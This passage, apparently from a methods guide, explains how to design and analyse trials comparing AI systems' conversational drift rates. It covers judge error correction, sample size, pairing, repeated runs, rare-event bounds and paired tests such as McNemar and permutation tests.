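Every term except σ²_sj / n_j shrinks as the number of items grows. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the whole of σ²_sj remains.

If σ_sj were 2 percentage points in the invented trial, each system's drift rate would have a separate error, typically about 2 points. The gap between the two rates would then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, from this source alone. With a single judge, the measured gap could easily be 5 or 11 points when the true gap was 8, even with a million scenarios. Averaging four judges would halve the standard deviation to 1.4 points.

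The size of the problem depends on the test and the judges. Anand measures reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems. For one judge drawn from six current models, the highest possible reliability was 0.798 on MT-Bench, a popular conversation test, and between 0.83 and 0.93 on three other sets of questions. Including a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge lowered the MT-Bench limit to 0.60.

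Better scoring instructions can help as much as more judges. In a matched comparison with the wider panel, a general 0-to-5 rating needed 18 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8, while MT-Bench's own instructions, which include some reference answers, needed only 3. Anand also found that 99.8% of repeated judgements were initially identical because a service was returning stored responses. A team that did not notice this would think its judge was almost perfectly consistent.

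Asking a judge to choose the better of two answers, rather than rate each one separately, nearly eliminated the disagreement about systems. The highest possible reliability with one judge rose to 0.986, although this test covered only 11 systems. But the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so it does not simply cancel out. The 8.6-point advantage is also larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons that Anand collected. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this, but only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled the order.

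But choosing the better answer does not give a drift rate. In the invented trial, the two systems have the same outcome in 172 of the 200 scenarios, and a judge forced to choose would still name a winner in each. For its main result, the team should score every conversation separately. It could then use pairwise judgements to decide which system's lapses were worse in the 18 scenarios where both drifted.

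Ordinary confidence intervals usually don't account for the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared the usual standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) with ones that included variation from judges, prompts and other settings. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller.

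More data can make intervals based on one judge and one prompt less reliable. Messing ran simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, to estimate the average result over three judges and five prompts. At 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained that average only 78% of the time. As the number of matches grew, the interval narrowed around the result from that judge and prompt, which could differ from the average.

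These figures are for single scores. A comparison avoids part of the error, because a judge that is equally strict with both systems moves both drift rates in the same direction. It does not remove the disagreement about particular systems, which Messing's model does not include.

Averaging scores from judges with different biases helps. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. But averaging cannot remove a bias that the judges share.

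### Why agreement with people is not enough

Many researchers check a judge against a sample of human scores, report high agreement and then run their statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo shows that this can produce a false finding even when done carefully. Six models from different providers graded 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed substantially with human ratings (0.66, where 1 is perfect). A test on those averages found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). Trained human raters had scored all the essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). As a group, the models had overrated the essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

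A judge with high agreement can still produce false positives. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small bias towards one arm looks statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one case with an agreement of 0.81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

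### Correcting the judge with human labels

The remedy is to have people score a random part of the data and use their labels to correct the rest. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and for the invented trial it would work as follows:

1. The team chooses the judge's model and prompt using separate practice conversations. If it adjusted the judge on the conversations used for the correction, it would underestimate the judge's errors.
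2. The judge scores all 400 conversations.
3. The team draws 50 scenarios at random. People score both systems' conversations in each one, without seeing the arm or the judge's verdict.
4. For each arm, the team subtracts the judge's drift rate in this sample from the human one. The result is that arm's correction.
5. It adds the correction to the judge's rate for all 200 conversations in that arm, then compares the two corrected rates.
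6. It calculates an interval that includes the uncertainty in the corrections.

Suppose that people and the judge each find drift in 10 of the standard system's 50 sampled conversations. For the modified system, people find 9 cases and the judge finds only 6. The correction is zero for the standard system and 3/50, or 6 percentage points, for the modified one. The corrected drift rates are 20% and 18%, so the gap between them falls from 8 points to 2.

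Correcting for the judge's errors also widens the interval. The raw verdicts would give an interval extending about 5 points on either side of the 8-point gap. If the judge missed one of the standard system's lapses and four of the modified system's, and raised one false alarm in each arm, the corrected interval would run from roughly −8 to 12 points. Because that range includes zero, the trial would no longer show that the modification helps.

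The sample of replies used to check the judge has to be random. In Crayton's study, the scorer's F1 score was 0.669 on a set weighted towards difficult replies and 0.916 on a balanced one. A team that checks only the hard cases will find useful examples of errors but misjudge how common they are.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per arm. That is a bare minimum for drift, because at a drift rate of 12%, 30 conversations would contain only three or four cases. The benefit of adding the judge's scores depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones:

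effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With n = 50 labelled scenarios out of N = 200 and ρ² = 0.4, adding the judge's verdicts gives about the same precision as 71 labels alone. The gain may be smaller in a paired comparison, where the judge has to predict the difference between the systems in each scenario. Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5% compared with using the human-style reference labels alone.

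Each arm needs its own correction for the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may not suit both equally well. In Li's study, reusing the judge's error rates from the old version of an agent increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In the example of the polite lapses, if the team applied the standard system's TPR of 90% and FPR of 2.5% to both arms, the correction would widen the 8-point gap to 9.1 points, even though the true gap was zero.

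That calculation uses another correction method, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. It solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The method is simple but needs good estimates of both error rates. Crayton tried it with 48 checked replies per arm. The method reduced one difference from 11.3 to 3.2 points, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to be useful.

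### Certifying that a drift rate is below a limit

An operator may also want to know whether one system's true drift rate is below a fixed limit, whatever the other system does. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this that allows for an imperfect judge. It first converts the limit L into the rate that the judge would report for a system exactly at that limit:

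L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L

It then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. For a 5% risk of certifying a system exactly at the limit, the judge's measured rate has to be below:

L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ]

In this formula, n is the number of conversations that the judge scores, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled conversations with and without drift. With a limit of 20%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the converted limit is 22%. If the judge scores 2,000 conversations and humans label 200, 40 of which show drift, the judge would have to flag fewer than about 18.9% of the conversations for the system to pass. More than three-quarters of the variance under the square root comes from the human labels, so scoring more conversations automatically would not help much.

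A poor judge can make this test weaker than using the human labels alone. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference was usually better than their test at recognising systems that were truly below the limit. Their test has the advantage of showing how often the judge misses failures and raises false alarms, which helps a team decide whether to replace the judge. It treats the human labels as correct, so cases on which people disagree remain a problem. If both systems pass, the operator knows that each is below the limit, but not which drifts less.

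## How large must the trial be?

The hypothetical team tested each system on 200 scenarios. The number it needs depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect, the significance level, the power, and how much the results vary between scenarios. For example, the team might want 80% power to detect a fall in the drift rate from 20% to 12% at the 5% significance level.

### If each system faced its own scenarios

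The simplest design gives each system its own random sample of n scenarios. The calculation has four steps:

1. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for the standard system and 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056 for the modified one.
2. The standard error of the gap between the two drift rates is √((0.16 + 0.1056)/n) = √(0.2656/n).
3. At a 5% significance level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true gap must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors.
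4. Setting 0.08 = 2.8 × √(0.2656/n) gives n = 2.8² × 0.2656 / 0.08² ≈ 326.

The team would need about 326 conversations per arm, or 652 in total. The last step divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a smaller difference takes many more conversations. Detecting a fall from 20% to 17% would take about 2,600 per arm.

Yes-or-no outcomes also vary most when the rate is near 50%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that distinguishing 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition.

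### What pairing saves

In the invented trial, both systems faced the same scenarios. Each scenario can then have a score of +1 if only the standard system drifts, −1 if only the modified one does, and 0 if the outcomes match. If the team expects 11% of scenarios to score +1 and 3% to score −1, the average score is 0.08, the same gap as before. The variance, using a formula that Wang derives, is:

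0.11 + 0.03 − (0.11 − 0.03)² = 0.1336

This is about half of the 0.2656 in the unpaired design. Putting it into step 4 gives 164 scenarios. A slightly more careful version takes into account that the 1.96 cutoff assumes no true difference, in which case the variance is 0.14:

n = (1.96 × √0.14 + 0.84 × √0.1336)² / 0.08² ≈ 170

The same refinement adds only about three conversations per arm to the unpaired design. Pairing therefore reduces the trial from 652 conversations to 340. For 90% power, the team would need about 226 scenarios.

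The saving depends on how often the two systems drift in the same scenarios. All the rows below have drift rates of 20% and 12%.

| Both drift | Only the standard system drifts | Only the modified system drifts | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 0% | 96 |
| 9% | 11% | 3% | 170 |
| 2.4% | 17.6% | 9.6% | 332 |

In the last row, drift in one system is unrelated to drift in the other, and pairing saves no scenarios.

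The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that a trial of fixed size would detect with the stated power. For 200 scenarios, with outcomes that differ in 14% of them, this difference is about 7.4 points. The invented trial was therefore just large enough, with about 86% power to detect a gap of 8 points. Halving the minimum detectable difference requires four times as many scenarios.

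### Why rewordings are not independent evidence

Rewording a scenario adds less evidence than writing a new one, so a team that finds 170 scenarios too many to write can't fully make up the difference by rewording a smaller set. The rewordings share whatever makes their scenario easy or hard to resist. If the modified system resists a fake order from a manager and the standard one gives in, the same will probably happen in the next wording.

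Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the number of observations needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of rewordings per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scenario. With six rewordings and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The team would then need 170 × 2.5 = 425 conversation pairs from 71 scenarios. It would write fewer than half as many scenarios but run about 850 conversations instead of 340.

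However many rewordings the team adds, each scenario counts for at most 1/ρ independent scenarios, or about 3.3 here. With 50 scenarios, therefore, no number of rewordings can give the equivalent of 170 independent scenarios.

Ignoring the design effect makes a trial look more precise than it is. If the invented team had used 33 scenarios, each worded six ways, its 198 conversation pairs would have provided only as much information as about 79 independent pairs. The minimum detectable difference would have been about 11.5 points, so the trial would probably have missed a gap of 8 points.

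The correlation can be much higher than 0.3. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Answers to questions from the same rule correlated at about 0.90, so the whole set was only as informative as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller found that allowing for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

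In a paired trial, ρ must be the correlation between the +1, 0 and −1 scores, not between one system's outcomes. A scenario that is hard in every wording raises both systems' drift rates, and much of this effect cancels when the team subtracts one rate from the other. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers estimated an overall rate only as precisely as 407 independent answers would have. But the shared prompts made comparisons between the models more precise, so applying the usual design effect to those comparisons would have adjusted their precision in the wrong direction.

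### More scenarios or more runs?

The team can also run each scenario several times. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a system's answers, but they cannot show how the systems would compare on other scenarios. Miller's sample-size formula separates the two sources of noise:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from the earlier calculation, and δ is the difference to detect. K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per scenario for each system, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between runs of the same scenario. ω² is the variance across scenarios in the true difference between the systems. Adding runs per scenario reduces the contribution of only the two σ² terms, while adding scenarios reduces the contribution of all three variance terms.

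In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

The invented trial cannot separate these terms, because it ran each system once per scenario. Suppose that further runs gave σ_A² = 0.06, σ_B² = 0.04 and ω² = 0.0336, which add up to the same 0.1336 as before. The formula, without the refinement that led to 170, would give these sizes:

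| Runs per system and scenario | Scenarios | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 328 |
| 2 | 103 | 412 |
| 5 | 66 | 660 |
| 10 | 54 | 1,080 |

If good scenarios are easy to obtain, running each one once per system is the cheapest design. Repeating runs saves money when scenarios are expensive. For example, if writing and checking one scenario costs as much as running 20 conversations, the trial would cost the equivalent of 3,608 conversations with one run per system, but only 1,980 with five. Running each scenario more than five times per system would save almost nothing more.

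In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived a general rule for this trade-off for a single model's score. The best number of runs per problem rises with the square root of a problem's cost relative to the cost of one run. They tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs each under two prompts. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed a model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little randomness to average out.

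Wang finds that averaging over repeated runs can greatly increase power. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion, but the two are compatible because Wang studies differences between models. Most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from the wide variation in question difficulty, but the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Subtracting one model's result from the other's therefore removes most of that variation and leaves the random noise in both sets of answers, which averaging reduces. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from randomness in the answers.

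With the invented numbers, unlimited runs would narrow the interval around the standard system's own drift rate by about 21%, but would halve the interval around the gap.

Wang's data come only from tests with correct answers, so a team studying drift should measure both kinds of noise itself. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs in a pilot, which is enough for a rough estimate of both. They used a temperature of 0.3, and their limit would probably be higher at settings that make answers more random.

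Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for repeated runs, because it changes the system under test and may only move the noise from runs to questions. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model would get each question either always right or always wrong. The randomness between runs would disappear, but the variance between questions would triple. Wang saw a similar shift in real data on a test of code understanding, where a lower temperature left the total noise about the same.

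Repeating the baseline is especially useful in a trial with several extra arms. If the sham-modified control, the paraphrase placebo and the modified system are all compared with one baseline run, and that run scores badly by chance, all three look better. In a pilot for Kaplan's study of cheaper ways to run models, this shared noise made up about half the variance in each arm's score. With two baseline samples per prompt, the correlation between arms fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

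### Stored responses that look like repeated runs

Repeated runs help only if the system generates a new answer each time. Some services save money by storing a response and returning it when the same request arrives again. When Anand repeated judgements, this storage at first caused 99.8% of the repeat calls to return identical text. The estimated noise between runs was therefore zero, and the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Anand detected the problem because the study had logged the identifier of every response.

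This fault could badly reduce the power of a drift trial. Suppose the team chose the last design in the table, with 54 scenarios and ten runs of each, but the service answered each scenario once and then returned nine copies of that answer. The trial would have about 36% power instead of 80%. If the team also counted the copies as independent evidence, its confidence interval would be far too narrow.

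The team should turn off response storage where it can, log response identifiers, and check for identical text before the main trial. Two long answers that match word for word at a normal temperature are a strong warning sign that the system reused a stored response.

### Rare drift

Some kinds of drift are too rare for a trial of this size to detect reliably. If a system drifts in a fraction p of conversations, the probability that it completes ten runs without drifting is (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when p ≈ 0.26, so if no drift appears in ten runs, the 95% upper bound on the drift rate is 26%.

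When a larger number of runs, n, produces no cases, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. Zero cases in 200 scenarios would give a bound of about 1.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who described it in 1983.

The same arithmetic shows how many runs it takes to see a rare event at all. For a 95% chance of at least one case of drift that occurs once in 1,000 runs, n must satisfy:

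1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95

This requires about 3,000 runs. For an event that occurs once in 100 runs, 299 are enough.

A prompt set that can put a useful limit on one system's rate of harmful answers may be far too small to show which of two systems is safer. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per arm, with 80% power and a 5% significance level. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the comparison would have only about 23% power, even with a more lenient one-sided test. But if a system gave no harmful answers to those 520 requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.57%.

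These calculations assume independent runs, so the team has to decide what counts as an independent run. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 recorded a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt. As Kaur points out, readers can work out the share of prompts with a harmful answer but not the share of answers that were harmful, which matters more to users. With an adaptive adversary, the independent unit is the whole attack, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial.

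Adding an attack that better distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones can be more useful than adding thousands of ordinary prompts. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If ordinary prompts produced harm once in 1,000 times in the unsafe system and half as often in the acceptable one, one failed attack would be as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts. However, the drift rate under such an attack is a different estimand and does not show how often drift would occur in ordinary use.

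### Why small trials exaggerate

A small trial can miss real differences, and it tends to overestimate the ones it detects. If the team in the invented example had used only 50 scenarios, it would have had about 30% power to detect the true gap of 8 points. The observed gap would usually need to be around 10 points to reach significance, so most significant results would be ones inflated by chance. The gap in those significant results would average more than 13 points.

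In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined on GLUE, then a popular set of language tests, had adequate power. The smallest of those tests had 147 items and could reliably detect only improvements of at least about 5.3 points, but the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points.

Card and colleagues also worked through an example in which a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one and gives the same outcome on 90% of items. With 500 items, the power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes the same problem in psychology and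 gives a factor of 1.58 at 40% power.

Exaggerated results also mislead whoever plans the next trial. If another laboratory took 13 points as the true gap, it would plan for just over 60 scenarios. That would give it about 40% power to detect the real gap of 8 points, so it might fail to confirm an effect that exists.

A team also cannot make up for a trial's small size by calculating its power from the gap it observed. Card and colleagues warn that this only restates the p-value. The invented trial's 86% power is meaningful only if the team set 8 points as the target beforehand.

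### Planning from a pilot

To use these formulas, the team needs to know how often the two systems' outcomes will differ and how strongly rewordings correlate. A pilot, a small trial before the main one, can provide estimates of both. If no pilot is possible, the team can use Wang's rule of thumb for tests with correct answers, which is that the variance of a paired difference is roughly p(1 − p). A baseline rate (p) of 20% gives a variance of 0.16 and a trial of about 197 scenarios. This is reasonably close to 170, although the rule has not been checked on drift.

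The trial should be large enough to detect the smallest improvement that would matter to an operator, rather than the difference seen in the pilot. A gap observed in 50 scenarios is very noisy, and a team that plans around an encouraging one will make the main trial too small.

A small pilot gives only an uncertain estimate of the variance, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding a margin. Suppose the outcomes differ in 7 of 50 pilot scenarios, or 14%. The 95% interval for that share runs from roughly 6% to 27%. If the true share were 20%, the team would need about 243 scenarios instead of the 170 implied by the pilot.

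For a design with both rewordings and repeated runs, simulation is often easier than a formula. Following the method of Card and colleagues, the team writes a program that simulates thousands of trials with the chosen gap and the variation seen in the pilot, then applies the planned statistical test to each one. The power is the share of simulated trials that give a significant result. The team increases the number of scenarios until the power reaches 80%.

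The main trial then needs new scenarios, and the final analysis should exclude the pilot's results. Otherwise the decision to continue can bias the result. Suppose a modification has no effect, and a team goes ahead only if the modified system does better in a pilot of 50 scenarios. The average gap in the pilots that pass would be about 4 points. Combining those results with results from 170 new scenarios would produce an apparent improvement of about 1 point. Kaplan avoided this by writing new questions after the preliminary run.

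A colleague can reduce the temptation further by reporting only how many pilot scenarios had different outcomes, without revealing which system drifted. The team needs only that number to plan the trial.

Sometimes the number of scenarios is already fixed, and the pilot can only show how small a difference the trial could reliably detect. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) had 268 questions and used the variance from a pilot to calculate a minimum detectable difference of 0.037 in F1 score. If the invented team could afford only 100 scenarios, its minimum detectable difference would be about 10.4 points, and it would have a 57% chance of detecting a gap of 8 points. It should calculate this before spending the money and, if it goes ahead, report the 10.4 points beside the result.

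## Which statistical test fits the data?

With 200 pairs of verdicts, the team needs to know how easily chance alone could have produced an 8-point gap. The answer depends on whether the test uses the pairing. For the invented trial, a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.004 and an unpaired test gives about 0.03, assuming the judge's verdicts are correct.

### McNemar's test

In 172 of the 200 scenarios, either both systems drifted or neither did. These scenarios can't show which system drifts less, so McNemar's test uses only the other 28, in which exactly one system drifted. If the modification made no difference, either system would be equally likely to be the one that drifted. The p-value is the probability that 28 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed 22 to 6.

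There are 2²⁸, or 268,435,456, possible sequences of 28 tosses, and 499,178 of them contain six heads or fewer. Doubling this number includes the equally uneven splits in the other direction:

p = 2 × 499,178 / 268,435,456 ≈ 0.0037

A test that ignores the pairing compares 40 out of 200 with 24 out of 200, as if each system had faced its own scenarios. The combined drift rate is 64/400, or 16%, so the calculation is:

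standard error = √(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0367

z = 0.08 / 0.0367 ≈ 2.18, which gives p ≈ 0.03

The confidence interval for the gap also becomes narrower with pairing. Using the +1, 0 and −1 scores from the sample-size calculation, it is:

0.08 ± 1.96 × √((0.14 − 0.08²) / 200) = 0.08 ± 0.051

The interval therefore runs from 2.9 to 13.1 points. Without the pairing it would run from 0.9 to 15.1.

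The interval is needed because the p-value does not depend on how many scenarios the systems agree on. A split of 22 to 6 would give the same p-value in a trial of 2,000 scenarios, but the gap would be only 0.8 percentage points.

McNemar's test comes in several versions. The calculation above is the exact test, which never exceeds its stated false-positive rate but is usually stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rates of five versions in 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, the exact test's average rate was 2.0%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its average rate was 3.5%, and it never exceeded 5% in any of those situations.

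In the invented trial, the mid-p value is about 0.002, so the choice between the exact and mid-p tests doesn't matter, but it can in closer cases. Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed a study of 161 cancer patients in which 16 reached a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost theirs. The exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.035. Computing both and reporting the smaller value raises the chance of a false positive, so a team should choose the test beforehand.

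### Swapping the labels by whole scenario

A permutation test applies the same reasoning to almost any kind of score. If the modification has no effect, the labels "standard" and "modified" are arbitrary, and swapping them should make no systematic difference. The test works as follows:

1. The team calculates the observed gap, here 8 points.
2. It tosses a coin for each scenario and, on heads, swaps the two systems' labels on everything that belongs to that scenario.
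3. It recalculates the gap from the relabelled data.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, say, 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least 8 points in either direction, after adding one to both counts to include the original data.

In the invented trial, a swap changes nothing in the 172 scenarios with matching outcomes and reverses the disagreement in the other 28. This is equivalent to the earlier coin-tossing experiment, so about 37 of the 10,000 gaps would be at least as large as the observed one. The permutation test and the exact McNemar test therefore had identical power and false-positive rates in Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no data.

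Suppose each system gets a severity score in five scenarios, and the standard system's score minus the modified system's is 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 9. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep the two systems' labels across the five scenarios, and 6 of them give a total of at least 9 in either direction, so p = 6/32 ≈ 0.19. Even if all five differences had favoured the modified system, p would have been 2/32, or about 0.06, which is the lowest value possible with five scenarios. Adding a hundred rewordings of each scenario would not change that limit, because there would still be only five pairs of labels to swap.

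Treating rewordings as independent breaks this limit and produces false positives, whereas ignoring the pairing usually reduces a trial's power. In the earlier variant of the trial, with 33 scenarios in six wordings each, the design effect was 2.5. If 14% of the 198 pairs disagreed and the gap was 8 points, a test that treated every pair as independent would give p ≈ 0.003. Allowing for the design effect raises this to about 0.06. If the modification had no effect, the test that assumed independence would still give a significant result about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

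Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a permutation test of this kind in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of three sizes to answer questions about Bangladeshi law, and compared them with the originals on 200 bar exam questions. Each version answered every question 18 times, with three runs for each combination of two languages and three ways of supplying the relevant law. Because the 3,600 answers per version came from only 200 questions, the test swapped the labels for all the answers to a question together.

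Accuracy rose by 7.3 and 6.3 points in the two smaller models, and both gains were significant after adjustment for testing three sizes (p < 0.001 for both). The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which was not significant (p = 0.60).

The same study measured a simple kind of drift, in which a model answers a Bangla question mostly in English. The original models did this in 44% to 53% of their answers and the fine-tuned ones in less than 1%. A test with 200,000 random swaps gave p < 0.001 for each size.

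The percentages exclude answers with no visible text outside the model's reasoning, which made up 596 of the largest fine-tuned model's 1,800 answers. Even if all 596 had counted as English, that model's English rate would have been 34%, still below the original's 44%. More seriously, the original and fine-tuned models received different prompts, so the p-values apply to the new weights and the new prompt together. Mahadi and colleagues also acknowledge that they added the tests after seeing the results.

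### Graded scores, times and turns

The choice of test depends on the type of outcome, but the labels always move by whole scenario.

| Outcome | Suitable test | What moves together |
|---|---|---|
| Drift or no drift, one run per system | McNemar's test | The scenario's two verdicts |
| Graded score | Wilcoxon signed-rank test, or permutation test on the mean | The scenario's two scores |
| Turn of first drift | Log-rank statistic with permuted labels | Both conversations, even if neither drifted |
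| Score at every turn | Permutation test on one summary per conversation | Both conversations with all their turns |
| Several rewordings or runs | Permutation test on scenario averages | Every conversation in the scenario |

**Graded scores.** Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for graded scores from small trials. The test ranks the scenarios by the size of the difference between the systems, then compares the ranks of the differences that favour each system. In Arawjo's simulations, its power on ratings from 1 to 5 was 47%, close to the 49% of the more familiar paired t-test. Both tests kept false positives below 5% on average.

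But a rank-based test can understate a rare, large increase in harm. If the modified system is one point less harmful than the standard system in nine scenarios and ten points more harmful in the tenth, the rank totals favour it 45 to 10, even though it is slightly more harmful on average. If the estimand is average harm, a permutation test on the mean is the better choice.

**Time to first drift.** Survival analysis summarises each arm with a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of conversations still free of drift after each turn:

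S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here n is the number of conversations still running without drift just before a turn, and d is the number that drift at that turn. If 10 of 200 conversations drift at the first turn and 19 of the remaining 190 drift at the second, the curve falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A conversation that ends early without drifting no longer counts towards n at later turns. This is valid only if the reason it ended is unrelated to its risk of drifting.

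*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports such curves for models before and after safety training, in dialogues of up to ten turns. The trained models' curves stayed higher on every set of dialogues, and the advantage persisted when a different score counted as a failure.

The log-rank test compares two such curves. At each turn, it compares the number of drifts in each arm with the number expected if both arms had the same hazard. The standard version assumes the two groups of conversations are unrelated, so in a paired trial the statistic's p-value should come from swapping arm labels within scenarios.

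More elaborate models estimate a hazard ratio, which is the risk per turn in one group divided by the risk per turn in the other. The estimate can depend on the model. In their study of systems that abandon correct answers, Li and colleagues compared high-risk with low-risk conversations using six survival models and got ratios from 1.87 to 2.67. A team that plans to report a hazard ratio should name its survival model in advance.

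Comparing when each system drifted can also make use of scenarios that McNemar's test discards. Suppose that in the 18 scenarios where both systems drifted, the modified system lasted longer in 14 and the standard system in 4. Across all scenarios, the modified system then lasted longer in 36 and the standard system in 10, and the p-value falls from 0.004 to about 0.0002. This is evidence that the modified system resists drift for longer, which is a different claim from saying that it drifts less often.

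If every turn is scored and each conversation has ten turns, 200 scenarios give 2,000 differences between the systems. These differences are not independent, because a conversation that has started to go wrong often continues to do so. With a correlation of 0.5 between differences from the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. If the systems did not actually differ, a test that treated turns as independent would then find a significant difference about 40% of the time.

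The simplest remedy is to reduce each conversation to one number, such as its average score or the share of turns with drift, before testing. To test whether the gap widens as conversations go on, the team can calculate the trend over turns in each conversation and compare the trends.

### The dispute over small trials

The interval from 2.9 to 13.1 points and Miller's recommendations both rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, though they deliberately set no exact cutoff.

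In a simulation of 80,000 tests with known true scores, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained a single model's true score only 92.5% of the time when the test had 100 questions. The intervals did worse on smaller tests and in many comparisons of two models.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, draws thousands of new sets of scenarios at random from those in the trial, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap for each set to see how much it varies. It was also unreliable in these simulations, because it doesn't allow for disagreements that the trial happened not to contain. In the extreme case where two systems give the same outcome in all 20 scenarios of a small trial, every redrawn set also has a gap of zero, and the interval has no width. The normal approximation fails in the same way.

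For a single system's drift rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson formula gives sensible results even near 0% and 100%. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. For paired comparisons and grouped questions, they recommend Bayesian models that represent the pairing or grouping. They use broad priors so that the data largely determine the result.

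Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for trials of fewer than 100 items, but Arawjo's simulations of 15 to 100 items only partly support this advice. On artificial paired yes-or-no data, which included very lopsided cases, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true gap 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On samples from real benchmarks, they contained it 83% of the time with 15 items and about 95% with 80 or more. The warning is therefore most relevant for very small trials and for those in which nearly all the disagreements go one way.

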